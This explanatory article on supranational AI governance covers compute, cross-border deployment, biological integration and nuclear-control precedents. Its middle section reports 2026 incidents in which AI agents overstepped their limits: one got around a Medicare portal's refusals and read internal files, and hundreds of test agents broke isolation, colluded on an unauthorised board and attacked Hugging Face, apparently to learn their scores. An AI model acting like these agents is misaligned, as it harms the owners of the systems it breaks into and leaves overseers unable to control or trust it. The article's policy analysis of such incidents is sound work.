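# Supranational governance of AI: computing power, deployment across borders, and the joining of AI to living bodies and tissue

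## What a supranational AI body would govern, and the arguments for and against one

Supranational governance of artificial intelligence (AI) means giving some decisions about the technology to a body whose rulings bind national governments. These decisions are who gets the computing power behind advanced AI, on what terms AI systems operate across borders, and how people may join AI to brains and living tissue. Proposals usually address one or two of these, and no known proposal would put all three under one body.

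The best-known proposal dates from spring 2023, when three co-founders of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, suggested a counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, to govern efforts towards superintelligence (AI that would far outdo human beings). António Guterres, the United Nations Secretary-General, soon supported the idea. Klein and Patrick recount this in the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Less than a year after the proposal, they judged that the search for a single institution had faded, though calls for a new UN institution have since revived it.

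### Compute, deployment and living tissue

Compute, short for computational resources, means the chips, software and data centres that developers need to build and run AI systems. This definition follows the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), a scientific assessment whose advisory panel includes nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. Developers use compute for both training and inference. Training builds a model by processing vast amounts of data and adjusting the model's internal values. Inference is running the finished model, as when a chatbot answers a question. Engineers usually measure a training run by its total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. Access to compute also matters outside the large AI companies. A hospital team that wants to train a model on its own X-rays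 will probably rent chips from a cloud provider, and whether it gets them can depend on price, a waiting list or another country's export rules.

Deployment means putting a system into operational use. A traveller in Lisbon may ask an assistant from a Californian company to change a hotel booking in Osaka, while servers in a fourth country do the work. If the assistant carries out the steps itself, it is an AI agent, meaning a system that pursues a goal through many steps, using tools and networks, with little or no human oversight. Incidents in 2026 showed that agents complicate questions of territory, because an agent can act on a machine in a country where nobody chose to deploy it.

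Biological integration means joining AI to living bodies or tissue. For example, a person who has lost the ability to speak may use an implant that records brain signals, which an AI model turns into words on a screen. Some researchers also build computers out of living neurons. The term "biological integration" has no settled legal meaning, so a treaty that used it would have to define it.

### What happens when a member state disagrees

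In an intergovernmental body, states cooperate but each keeps the right to refuse. In 2018 Canada and France proposed an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) recounts that the United States vetoed the plan at the G7, the group of seven large rich democracies. That one refusal was enough to move negotiations to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly wealthy states, and the project continued as the Global Partnership on AI.

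A supranational body can bind its member states, or persons within them, without each state's consent to each decision, because states consent to its authority when they join. The European Union is the working example, and its AI Act is a regulation. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) explains that a regulation takes effect without any national measure, that private companies must obey it, and that individuals can rely on it in the ordinary courts of any member state. The Act's rules for foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other products rest, therefore apply in France, Germany and Italy, although all three had misgivings about them.

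Golpayegani and colleagues use "supranational" more loosely, to include the OECD, the G20 and UNESCO. In the narrower sense, these are intergovernmental. UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI has the assent of 193 states, but each decides how far to apply it. The United States has not adopted it, despite rejoining UNESCO in 2023. Treaties fall in between, since they bind only the states that choose to ratify them. The Council of Europe's convention on AI is one such treaty, and according to Golpayegani and colleagues, no signatory had ratified it by March 2026.

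*Regulating Artificial Intelligence: Proposal for a Global Solution* (Erdélyi and Goldsmith, 2020) uses Abbott and Snidal's method of grading international law by how precise its rules are, how strictly they bind states, and whether states have given a third party the power to interpret and apply them. This delegation distinguishes a supranational body, because a treaty can be precise and binding but still leave each government to judge its own conduct.

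### Why compute looks governable

Many plans for international AI bodies start from compute. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an agency to monitor national regimes and a separate non-proliferation agreement for advanced chips, both based on compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains the reasons for starting there at greatest length. Developers need data, algorithms and compute. Anyone who has data or an algorithm can copy it for almost nothing, but chips are physical objects, which gives regulators four advantages: outsiders can detect large amounts of compute, its holders can withhold it, anyone with access can count it, and very few firms supply it.

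Larger data centres are easier to detect. Amazon's cloud arm announced a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips. A unit of eight such chips draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the cluster's 2,500 units would draw about 25.5 megawatts, excluding networking, storage and cooling. A building that uses this much power needs permits and a power allocation, and most such buildings are easy to find on satellite images. But an operator can hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant, and finding the building doesn't show what runs in it. An inspector needs the operator's records to learn that, and requiring operators to hand them over raises privacy objections.

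Access to computing power can be withheld because two users cannot use the same chip at the same moment, and because whoever has the chip can cut off its network or power. Ideas cannot be cut off this way, and the United States government failed when it tried to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm, in the 1970s. Computing power can also be counted. Chips come in whole numbers and have measurable speed, memory and bandwidth, and a law can attach duties to the total number of operations in a training run, though Sastry and colleagues admit that methods for measuring that total are not yet fully standard.

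The supply of advanced chips is highly concentrated. In 2020 the Taiwanese company TSMC had roughly 90 per cent of the market for making advanced chips (10 nanometres and below) for other companies. TSMC relies on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Nvidia had more than 90 per cent of the market for data-centre graphics chips. These figures come from 2024 or earlier, and Sastry and colleagues expect that such shares could change.

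These advantages apply much more to training a model than to using it. A single copy of a finished model runs on fairly little compute, so regulators are unlikely to find every deployment. Sastry and colleagues conclude that governments must supervise development as well. But regulating training through compute may also be getting harder. They note that training would be harder to detect if developers could spread a run over many sites, and Bengio and colleagues report early experiments with this. Developers have also learned to improve results by using more compute at inference, which a legal threshold based only on training compute does not count.

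### When national rules fall short

That regulators can get a grip on compute does not show that anybody above the state should have it. Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, identify four conditions that give states a reason to move an issue to the international level, and each can serve as a test:

- Cross-border harm: the damage occurs in a country other than the one where the developer built or trained the system.
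- Regulatory arbitrage: firms relocate to escape stricter rules.
- Uneven capacity: some states lack the means to regulate, which leaves gaps.
- Incompatible standards: differing national requirements split markets or make safety measures less effective.

The tests rest on an older argument about spillovers. Erdélyi and Goldsmith reason that when an activity has effects abroad, national rules conflict for anyone subject to more than one set of them, and domestic lawmakers have little ability or will to control the effects of their choices in other countries. They conclude that only rules that reach as far as the effects can control them. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) adds another reason, which is that AI development itself spans several countries. According to *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), disputes over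 jurisdiction and applicable law already hamper privacy rules and will almost certainly extend to AI.

The word "only" makes that conclusion too strong. A jurisdiction with a large market doesn't need a world body to set terms for foreign firms that want to sell there, as the EU does through the AI Act. Smaller states lack that market power, so the spillover argument is strongest for them.

Incident counts support the argument less strongly than its advocates suppose. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* (2025), whose contributors come largely from Chinese institutions, argues for a system centred on the United Nations and cites a rise in documented AI incidents from about 400 in 2019 to over 7,900 in 2024. Such counts grow with press attention as well as with harm, and they do not separate incidents that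 crossed a border from those that stayed within one country.

Compute gives a mixed result on the four tests. A developer turned away by one country may rent chips in another, and a model from a poorly supervised training run can do harm anywhere. Computing capacity is also uneven, and *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) lists the lack of it among the obstacles that keep some groups from benefiting from the technology. Dennis and colleagues found strong benefits in international oversight of compute providers, the companies that rent out chips, but lower or mixed benefits for chip distribution. The lower result weakens the case for a world body that decides who gets compute, since distribution is the closest to allocation of the nine policy areas they examined. *What should be internationalised in AI Governance?*, a summary of the study from the Centre for Future Generations,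 one of the partner institutes, would leave the low-scoring areas to national governments or looser cooperation. But the framework concerns what states have an incentive to share, and a country with no chips may see distribution differently from one that makes them.

Deployment passes every test. Bengio and colleagues observe that a small number of models underlie services in health care, finance and education, so one fault can surface in many places at once. Nearly two thirds of the notable models of 2024 came from the United States and about a quarter from China, which leaves most governments to regulate products from abroad. *Position: AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols, Not Just Laws* (2026) notes that a system may count as low risk in one jurisdiction and high risk in another, which leads to duplicate assessments. The paper proposes a modest remedy, a common technical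 format for describing risks that would sit alongside national laws. If such a standard is costly to meet, however, it will favour large incumbents over small firms and companies from poorer countries.

The case for a supranational body is harder to judge for biological integration. None of the nine areas in the Dennis study concerns it. A faulty implant physically harms mainly the person who has it, and a national health regulator usually oversees such devices, so the test of cross-border harm gives little support for international rules. Arbitrage looks like a more serious concern, since a company could run its trials where the rules are loosest. Brain recordings can also be sent to foreign servers like any other data, and a patient who emigrates will want a clinic that can service the device. These considerations support common standards more strongly than they support a body that can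 issue binding orders.

### One institution or many

Even when an issue needs international rules, several institutions could make them instead of one. Cihon and colleagues examined this choice by looking at the history of other treaties. They treat centralisation as a matter of degree, defined by how far one global institution handles the coordination, oversight or regulation of a set of issues. World trade is highly centralised under the World Trade Organization (WTO). Environmental diplomacy is fragmented among institutions that differ in scope, membership and often in rules.

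One argument for a central body is that it could be powerful enough to influence other agreements. WTO rules are so powerful that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with them. Where no institution has final authority, agreements can work against each other. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged replacing ozone-depleting chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases, and only a much later amendment addressed the conflict. A single body is also cheaper to take part in, because each extra forum requires delegates, travel, reports and scarce machine-learning experts. These costs are hardest on poorer states and civil society groups.

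One argument against a supranational AI body is that international agreement is slow. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26 per cent cut in tariffs. In the Uruguay Round, which opened in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38 per cent cut. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and eight more to enter into force. Cihon and colleagues expect talks to be hardest when a few states have far larger stakes in a technology than the rest, and when industry knows more about it than governments do. AI fits both descriptions, and its best systems improve noticeably from month to month.

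A central body may also be brittle. Lobbyists have only one institution to win over, and an organisation that cannot adapt to a changing subject may collapse or, perhaps worse, survive and block a better one. But powerful actors can capture a system of many institutions too, since they can afford to send people to every meeting. Designers can write in sunset clauses or periodic renegotiation, so Cihon and colleagues treat brittleness as a fault of particular designs more than of centralisation.

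The trade-off between wide membership and strong duties is harder to avoid through design. Negotiators of the Paris Agreement on climate change settled for few legal obligations so that the American president could join without the Senate, and the United States left anyway. The problem is acute for compute because a central body would get its power from the states that host the chokepoints in the chip supply. Those states have the least to gain from submitting to a vote, since they can already restrict chips by themselves.

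One drawback of fragmentation is forum shopping, the practice of taking an issue to whichever body suits one's interests. Rich countries moved the issue of intellectual property in trade from a UN conference to a specialised agency and then to the WTO, over the protests of developing states. Campaigners used the same tactic to win the treaty against landmines, so it does not always weaken the rules. Cihon and colleagues recommend watching whether existing bodies conflict, coordinate and fill gaps before anyone creates a central one, because a badly designed institution that nobody can remove would be worse than fragmentation. They also raise the possibility that the obstacle is rivalry among great powers, which no institutional design would resolve and which would continue inside a new institution.

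Klein and Patrick of the Carnegie Endowment start from that rivalry and expect a regime complex, meaning several overlapping international bodies and agreements on one subject, with none above the rest. Climate policy already works this way, with a UN convention, a scientific panel, development banks, smaller groups of states and a network of cities. They argue that this arrangement suits AI because different institutions can build scientific understanding, set standards, spread the benefits and look after collective security at the same time. Membership can vary by issue, with some matters open to everyone and others limited to a few capable or like-minded states. Work can also begin on non-binding terms, without waiting years for a treaty.

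They concede two drawbacks. No one coordinates the whole system, so gaps and contradictions appear and governments become hard to hold to account. Dissatisfied states can also set up rival bodies, and cyberspace is a warning of how far that can go. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *International Affairs*, also prefer to strengthen the existing weak regime complex, which they consider the most desirable and realistic course. Both papers base much of their argument on what is realistic. That is a sound reason to expect a regime complex, but it does not show that one could stop a determined state from breaking the rules, and a structure without hierarchy has no obvious way to do so.

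Coordination of any kind also has drawbacks. Bengio and colleagues, who make no policy recommendations, list limits on national sovereignty, fewer regulatory experiments, long negotiations between countries with different values, and less freedom to fit rules to local conditions. The loss of experiments deserves particular weight while nobody knows which safeguards work. If twenty countries try different rules, some of them may learn something, whereas a mistaken global rule would apply everywhere.

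### Legitimacy and five questions for any such body

A body that can overrule governments needs legitimacy, the acceptance it can claim because of who takes part, how it decides and what it achieves. Erdélyi and Goldsmith warn that rules without such acceptance remain symbolic and don't change behaviour. In their view, acceptance has mainly social roots but also depends on whether the rules fit a society's moral values, so rules that apply across borders have to reconcile conflicting moral codes.

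Participation, procedure and results can conflict. UNESCO's Recommendation had very broad participation but is not binding. A handful of chip-producing states could probably enforce a rule on compute within months, but most of the world would have had no say in it. Who takes part also affects what a body works on. Klein and Patrick of the Carnegie Endowment suggest that international discussion has focused more on AI's dangers than its benefits partly because prominent initiatives have under-represented policymakers from poorer countries, where debate tends to centre on development.

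General arguments for or against world bodies settle little until someone names the powers in question. Five questions bring them out, for a working institution as much as for a draft treaty:

1. What may the body decide?
2. Who gave it that power?
3. How would it know of a breach?
4. What can it do about one?
5. Who stays outside?

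## AI agents that crossed borders in 2026

Two incidents in 2026 test the common claim that national regulation does not fit AI systems whose parts and effects lie in several countries. In June, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government website. In July, hundreds of the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The agents were doing research or taking tests inside OpenAI at the time, not working for customers.

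### The Medicare portal

*Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament. OpenAI had set an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it tried a website where researchers look up aggregate statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The site refused some of its requests, but the agent got around the refusals. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and left a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or credentials.

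The way agents work may explain why a program that was looking up statistics would do this. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for an Australian government department, describes an agent as a language model running in a loop, in which it plans a step, acts, observes the outcome and plans again. An agent can therefore treat a refusal as another obstacle to plan around, unless the developer has made it stop there.

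The damage was small. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) discusses the breach alongside earlier Australian ones, such as the 2022 theft of personal and health claims data on about 9.7 million customers of the insurer Medibank. The delay angered the government. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI began reviewing past agent activity only after the Hugging Face attack, and its security team had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August. On 10 September the team emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, uses for security tips from the public. Staff found the email the next day, began to validate it after the weekend and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard of the breach nine days after the email was sent.

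OpenAI had an earlier chance to mention the breach when its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles about a week before the email, although no published record shows that Altman knew of it by then. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public in New York on 24 September, Australian time. He criticised OpenAI's delay and said that investigators would also ask why the government's systems had detected nothing.

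The first official account was incomplete as well. Marles said in September that the agent's contacts with three other Australian sites, including the Institute of Health and Welfare, looked entirely normal. According to the later reconstruction, the agent tried to get non-public data from the institute. A failed attempt may leave little for the target to notice, and the Australian government had to rely on OpenAI to explain what the agent had been trying to do.

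### What Australia could demand

Australia could compel very little. Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, said in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push* (2026) that "we have no federal oversight of AI models". The government had an AI Safety Institute and, since July, an Office of AI to oversee national standards. It set up a taskforce, and the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, helped with a forensic investigation of the government's own systems. The government depended on OpenAI for an account of the agent's actions, and OpenAI had voluntarily offered a briefing and supporting evidence.

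In October, OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave evidence to the Australian parliament. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that both companies acknowledged they could choose whether to report a breach by their agents, and that both said they would welcome a law requiring them to report.

The criminal law is less clear. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a repost of another outlet's news, states that the agent broke no current law. It gives a different reason for the lack of a federal police investigation, which is that nobody had formally reported a crime. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Albanese did not answer directly when journalists asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges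 because it had not technically broken the law. Several Australian experts had called for a prosecution, but there has been none, so no court has considered who, if anyone, commits the offence when an agent does something its developer did not intend.

On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. It plans a regulator that could penalise AI companies for breaching safety duties, refusing independent checks of their models or failing to report incidents quickly. Companies that report by a deadline, still to be set, could expect some protection from penalties. Officials will also consider a "failure to prevent" offence for developers that don't take reasonable steps to stop their models from doing harm. The bill is due in 2027. Albanese says the full review remains secret for national security reasons, so outsiders cannot check how well the recommendations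 fit the facts.

Australia, a middle-sized country that had no power over OpenAI in June, expects to gain some by passing its own legislation. It will be able to fine a company that does business in Australia, but it would still need the cooperation of the company or the US government to search that company's servers in the United States.

### Hugging Face

The second attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out (*OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, August 2026). The agents had been taking a cybersecurity test. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined their records in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026). OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated from each other, but they exchanged more than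 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR interpreted their main motive as finding out how the test would score them.

Hugging Face has its headquarters in New York, so both it and OpenAI, which owned the attacking agents, are American companies. The incident was international because the platform has users all over the world and a number of authorities took an interest. Hugging Face noticed the attack first, but its chief executive, Clem Delangue, still had to ask OpenAI for the agents' complete records so that independent researchers could work out what had happened. *OpenAI rogue agent cyberattack prompts Hugging Face CEO to demand transparency* (Shah, 2026) reports that Delangue travelled to San Francisco to meet OpenAI, which confirmed the meeting and promised a technical report within weeks.

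Officials in the United States used their existing powers. The attorney general of Alabama issued a subpoena to learn whether OpenAI's safety controls and oversight had violated the state's consumer protection law, as Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*. Senator Josh Hawley sent 16 questions with a deadline of 1 October and called it reckless to continue testing after OpenAI detected the behaviour, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*. Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach* describes letters to Altman from members of a Senate homeland security subcommittee. Only the subpoena compels an answer, and neither it nor the letters have led to a known public release of the agents' records.

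The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection and competition law, has wider powers to compel documents. Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (September 2026) that on 30 September an FTC official had confirmed an inquiry into OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (September 2026) that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, so the attack cannot have prompted it. The FTC usually keeps investigations confidential and has published no findings from this one.

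Stegmüller reports in *Hugging-Face-Hack* that the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises providers of general-purpose models under the AI Act, also requested detailed information from OpenAI and Anthropic about security incidents during their cybersecurity tests. There is a dispute about whether the Act covers tests that take place before a model's release. Both incidents involved agents in internal use, so a law that starts to apply when a product reaches the market might not cover them.

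The fullest public accounts of the attack are those that OpenAI, METR and the research group Redwood published on 26 August. No regulator required them. OpenAI deserves some credit for giving outsiders access, but a country that relies on voluntary reports depends on the next developer making the same choice.

### The many-hands problem

When several parties contribute to a harm, each may hold too little of the evidence to explain it and too little of the responsibility to answer for it. Lawyers call this the many-hands problem. With an AI agent there are usually four parties:

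- The developer trained the model and knows what it did in tests.
- The deployer set the task and decided which tools and networks the agent could use.
- The host runs the servers or the cloud service, and can see traffic and shut down machines.
- The victim has the logs of the computer that the agent entered, and knows which files mattered.

Responsibility is similarly divided between OpenAI and Services Australia, so an investigator would need to hear from both. OpenAI had removed the usual safeguards and given the agent internet access. Services Australia was running the statistics portal on an old system, and after the breach the responsible minister asked for the portal's data to be moved to a better-protected platform.

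The two incidents are easy cases, though, because OpenAI was both developer and deployer. Suppose a Kenyan insurer builds a claims agent on an American model and rents servers in Ireland, and the agent opens files at a hospital in Brazil. The American developer may never see the agent's instructions. The Irish host sees only traffic, and the Brazilian police have a server log that traces the agent only to a rented address. Even if the authorities in all four countries did their jobs properly, they might still not know what happened.

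*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the EU's AI Act assumes that a system has clear limits when it goes into use, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that the law can divide duties among distinct roles. Agents strain all three assumptions. They also widen the gap between what a model's provider knows and what firms further down the supply chain know, and requiring the provider to disclose more doesn't close that gap when someone else holds the information. Agents also blur the division of enforcement between national market surveillance authorities and the AI Office. The paper is a legal analysis, not a study of enforcement in practice, but it bears directly on the case for supranational rules because it suggests that even a binding supranational law has trouble when responsibility is spread across many actors.

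Gardhouse and colleagues also describe an agent that Anthropic set up to run an office vending machine. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal* the same system lost more than 1,000 dollars and gave away a games console. The sums are trivial, but a regulator who had tested the agent only in Anthropic's offices would have overestimated it.

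### Twenty regulators and the weakest link

The usual argument for governing AI above the level of the state is that protection depends on the weakest national regulator. Suppose that 20 jurisdictions each have a 0.95 probability of supervising AI developers adequately, and that their failures are independent. The probability that all 20 succeed is 0.95^20, or about 0.36, which leaves a 64 per cent chance that at least one fails. To raise the probability that all 20 succeed to 0.95, each would need a probability of about 0.997, or about a 1 in 390 chance of failure.

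The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often AI supervision is adequate. The calculation applies only when a single lapse exposes everyone, for instance because a developer can move to the lax jurisdiction and run agents on the open internet from there. When poor supervision harms only the country that practises it, the 19 countries with adequate supervision still benefit from it.

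Independence is doubtful too, because regulators copy each other's rules and may rely on the same tests. Suppose there is a 3 per cent chance that a shared test is faulty and all 20 fail together. Suppose also that they otherwise fail independently, at a rate that keeps each one's overall reliability at 0.95. The probability that all are adequate then rises to about 0.64, but the probability that all fail at once also rises, from practically zero to 3 per cent.

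The figure of 20 probably overstates the difficulty, because few jurisdictions have a frontier developer to supervise. If one home regulator covered every such developer, the probability would return to 0.95, and with two it would be about 0.90. If one covered most of them, lapses elsewhere would still happen but would matter less. However, a failure by the main regulator would expose every country. This supports concentrating supervision, but it doesn't show that the supervisor has to be supranational, because an American agency and a world agency that were equally reliable would give the same probability.

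In June 2026 the Medicare portal had no check by either the developer's home state or the state where the agent acted. If each state had an independent 0.95 probability of catching a fault, both would miss it only once in 400 times, compared with once in 20 for one state alone.

### Would home-state law be enough?

Both incidents trace back to one developer in one country, which is a serious objection to supranational governance. OpenAI held the agents' records and found the Medicare breach by searching them, without a foreign authority's help. American law could require every developer to make such searches and to tell foreign governments promptly when an agent has entered a computer on their territory. Models from Anthropic, also an American company, breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations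 during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). The United States and China produce most notable models, so national laws in those two countries could cover most of them.

The Medicare dates allow a rough estimate of what a duty to notify would achieve.

| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Days | What would shorten it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breach to OpenAI's internal record | 19 June to 12 August | 54 | A duty to monitor agents while they run |
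| Record to first email | 12 August to 10 September | 29 | A deadline for reporting |
| Email to the Prime Minister's office | 10 to 19 September | 9 | A staffed contact point in each government |
| Prime Minister's office to the public | 19 to 24 September | 5 | A rule on publication |

A three-day notification deadline would have saved 26 of the 97 days, or slightly more if OpenAI found the breach earlier in August than its record shows. More than half of the delay came before the company had noticed anything. A deadline that starts at discovery would not shorten that period, and may even reward a developer for not looking, so a duty to notify should be paired with a duty to monitor. The receiving side needs rules as well, since the report spent nine days inside the Australian government.

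International law already imposes duties of this kind. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, states agreed a convention requiring a country that has a nuclear accident to notify any other country the radiation may reach, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. The International Health Regulations require a state to notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of assessing an outbreak as a possible international emergency. Neither arrangement needed a supranational regulator. No comparable arrangement exists for AI, and the incident channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026 would not have helped Australia.

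However, home-state law depends on the home state's political will. The Alabama subpoena and the senators' questions concerned an American victim, partly because Hawley wrote two weeks before Albanese made the Medicare breach public. But American regulators answer to American voters, and Australians have no vote on how strict those regulators are. Home-state law also relies on the developer holding the evidence. If anyone can download a model, an agent built on it can run on a stranger's machine, and the developer will have no record to search.

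Even so, the two incidents fit the reply better than the original claim. The main failure in June was in the flow of information, and American and Australian law together could repair most of that. The claim is stronger for chains like the Kenyan insurer's, which the events of 2026 did not test.

### A federated scheme, and what it cannot do

A federated scheme is a middle option between separate national laws and a world regulator, in which each authority keeps control of its own territory under rules that all have agreed. Reid and colleagues use the term for organisations. They distinguish singular governance, where one organisation controls every agent, from federated governance, where several organisations share an environment and a set of rules and each gives up some reach, and from open environments, where there is no central authority. OpenAI believed it was running its July test under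 singular governance, until the agents got out into an open environment. The framework concerns agents that deal with each other, so applying it to states, or to an agent using an ordinary website, goes somewhat beyond its scope.

Air traffic control is a working example of coordination between states. When an airliner flies from France into Germany, the French control centre sends the flight's details ahead, and the German centre takes over at a point the two have agreed in writing. Each country licenses its own controllers. The common standards come from the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency that cannot impose fines. If the aircraft crashes, the state where it came down leads the investigation. It must notify the states where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and the state where its operator is based. Each of these states may send a representative and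 must supply relevant information on request.

That last rule directly addresses the many-hands problem. If a similar rule had covered AI agents, Australia would have led the inquiry into the Medicare breach, and the United States would have had to give Australia any relevant information it held on OpenAI's agent.

A single supranational regulator would instead license the controllers of both countries and could close either centre. The table adapts the two designs to AI agents and applies the five questions to each.

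| | Supranational regulator | Federated scheme |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What may it decide? | Binding rules and orders for developers everywhere | Common minimum rules; each state gives the orders |
| Who gave it that power? | Member states, once, by treaty | Member states, rule by rule |
| How would it know of a breach? | Its own inspectors and direct reports from companies | Notices from the home state or the victim state |
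| What can it do about one? | Fine the developer or halt the agent itself | Ask the home state to act, or restrict access to its own market |
| Who stays outside? | States that refuse to accept its orders | States that refuse even to share information |

The federated design requires less of governments and allows overlapping checks, but it can fail where two systems meet. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing 71 people. A Swiss company controlled that airspace for Germany, and a German court later found that the arrangement had no valid legal basis. Many parties were involved there too, even though the two countries were friendly neighbours that had cooperated for decades.

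Agents also lack equivalents of the registration, flight plan and broadcast identity that air traffic controllers rely on to track an airliner. The agent that reached the Medicare portal had no comparable mark of origin, and nobody in Australia knew that there was anything to hand over. Reid and colleagues list standards for agent identity among the gaps that researchers and standards bodies still have to fill. Until those standards exist, a victim state will often not know which government to contact.

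Under a federated scheme, Australia could ask the United States to stop an agent. If the United States refused, Australia could block the agent's traffic or exclude the company from the Australian market. A supranational regulator could order the agent stopped, but only if the United States had joined and agreed to obey.

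## Nuclear materials under international control, from the Baruch Plan to Euratom

People who want a world body for AI usually point to nuclear energy. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would own every dangerous nuclear plant. The plan failed, and in 1957 states founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects plants that others own. The same year, six European states agreed to create the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), which holds legal title to its members' civilian enriched uranium and plutonium. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, has said he would prefer an AI body similar to the IAEA.

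### An authority that would own the dangerous plants

Early in 1946 an American government committee under Dean Acheson asked five consultants, led by David Lilienthal, how the world could control atomic energy. The consultants first tried to design an inspection system but gave up, as they explain in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946). Most of the steps toward building a reactor and a bomb are the same, and they use the same mines and plants. If every country may mine and enrich uranium and only promises not to build bombs, each has reason to suspect the others, and that suspicion gives it a motive to cheat.

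Inspection also had practical problems. The consultants cited an estimate that a single diffusion plant, which enriches uranium, would need 300 inspectors. Inspectors would have to question people of every rank and keep track of scientists and probably students, and few able people would want such dreary police work. An agency that only inspected would also fall behind the science, and its inspectors could not search intelligently for a factory if they had never heard of the principle it worked on.

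The consultants therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority to run the dangerous activities itself and leave the rest to nations and companies. This would make inspection much easier, because any enrichment plant the authority didn't run would be a violation, and inspectors wouldn't have to establish its purpose, as they must where countries may lawfully enrich uranium. The scheme depended on uranium being the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction. The consultants admitted that the problem would be vastly harder if atomic energy could come from clay or iron.

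Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented the American plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces his speech. An international authority would own or manage all potentially dangerous atomic activities and license the others. It alone could do research on atomic explosives, so that it would know more than any cheat. Its plants and stockpiles would be spread around the world. Baruch estimated that a country that seized one of these plants might have a bomb within 12 months. Because this left little time for debate, he wanted swift punishment, with no veto for the permanent members of the UN Security Council in this one field. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) points out that automatic punishment went much further than Acheson and Lilienthal had recommended. The United States would not stop making bombs or dispose of its existing ones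 until an adequate control system was working.

### Inspection first or disarmament first

The Soviet ambassador, Andrei Gromyko, answered five days later with a draft convention, available in a Soviet document collection on the Marxists Internet Archive. States would ban atomic weapons, destroy their stocks within three months and pass laws against violations within six. The draft had no inspectors and left enforcement to each government, but it would have bound every state, including those outside the United Nations.

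In a February 1947 speech printed in the UN Security Council's *Security Council Official Records* (1947), Gromyko argued that the ban should not wait for a full control system because the United States was still making bombs and using them as political leverage. He defended the veto over sanctions as a founding principle of the UN, but accepted that a control body could make some of its own decisions by majority vote. The two sides were therefore closer on voting than their speeches suggested.

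The Commission had already adopted the American principles on 30 December 1946, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. A contemporary press report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946* treats the veto over punishment as the only major disagreement. *A forerunner of the NPT?*, written four decades later by Goldschmidt, who had advised the French delegation, gives more weight to whether inspection or disarmament would come first. The United States wanted the Soviet Union opened to inspection first because it was cutting its conventional forces and relied on the bomb to hold back Soviet divisions in Europe. The Soviet Union relied on secrecy about the location of its factories to protect them from atomic attack, so it wanted the American bombs eliminated before it allowed inspection.

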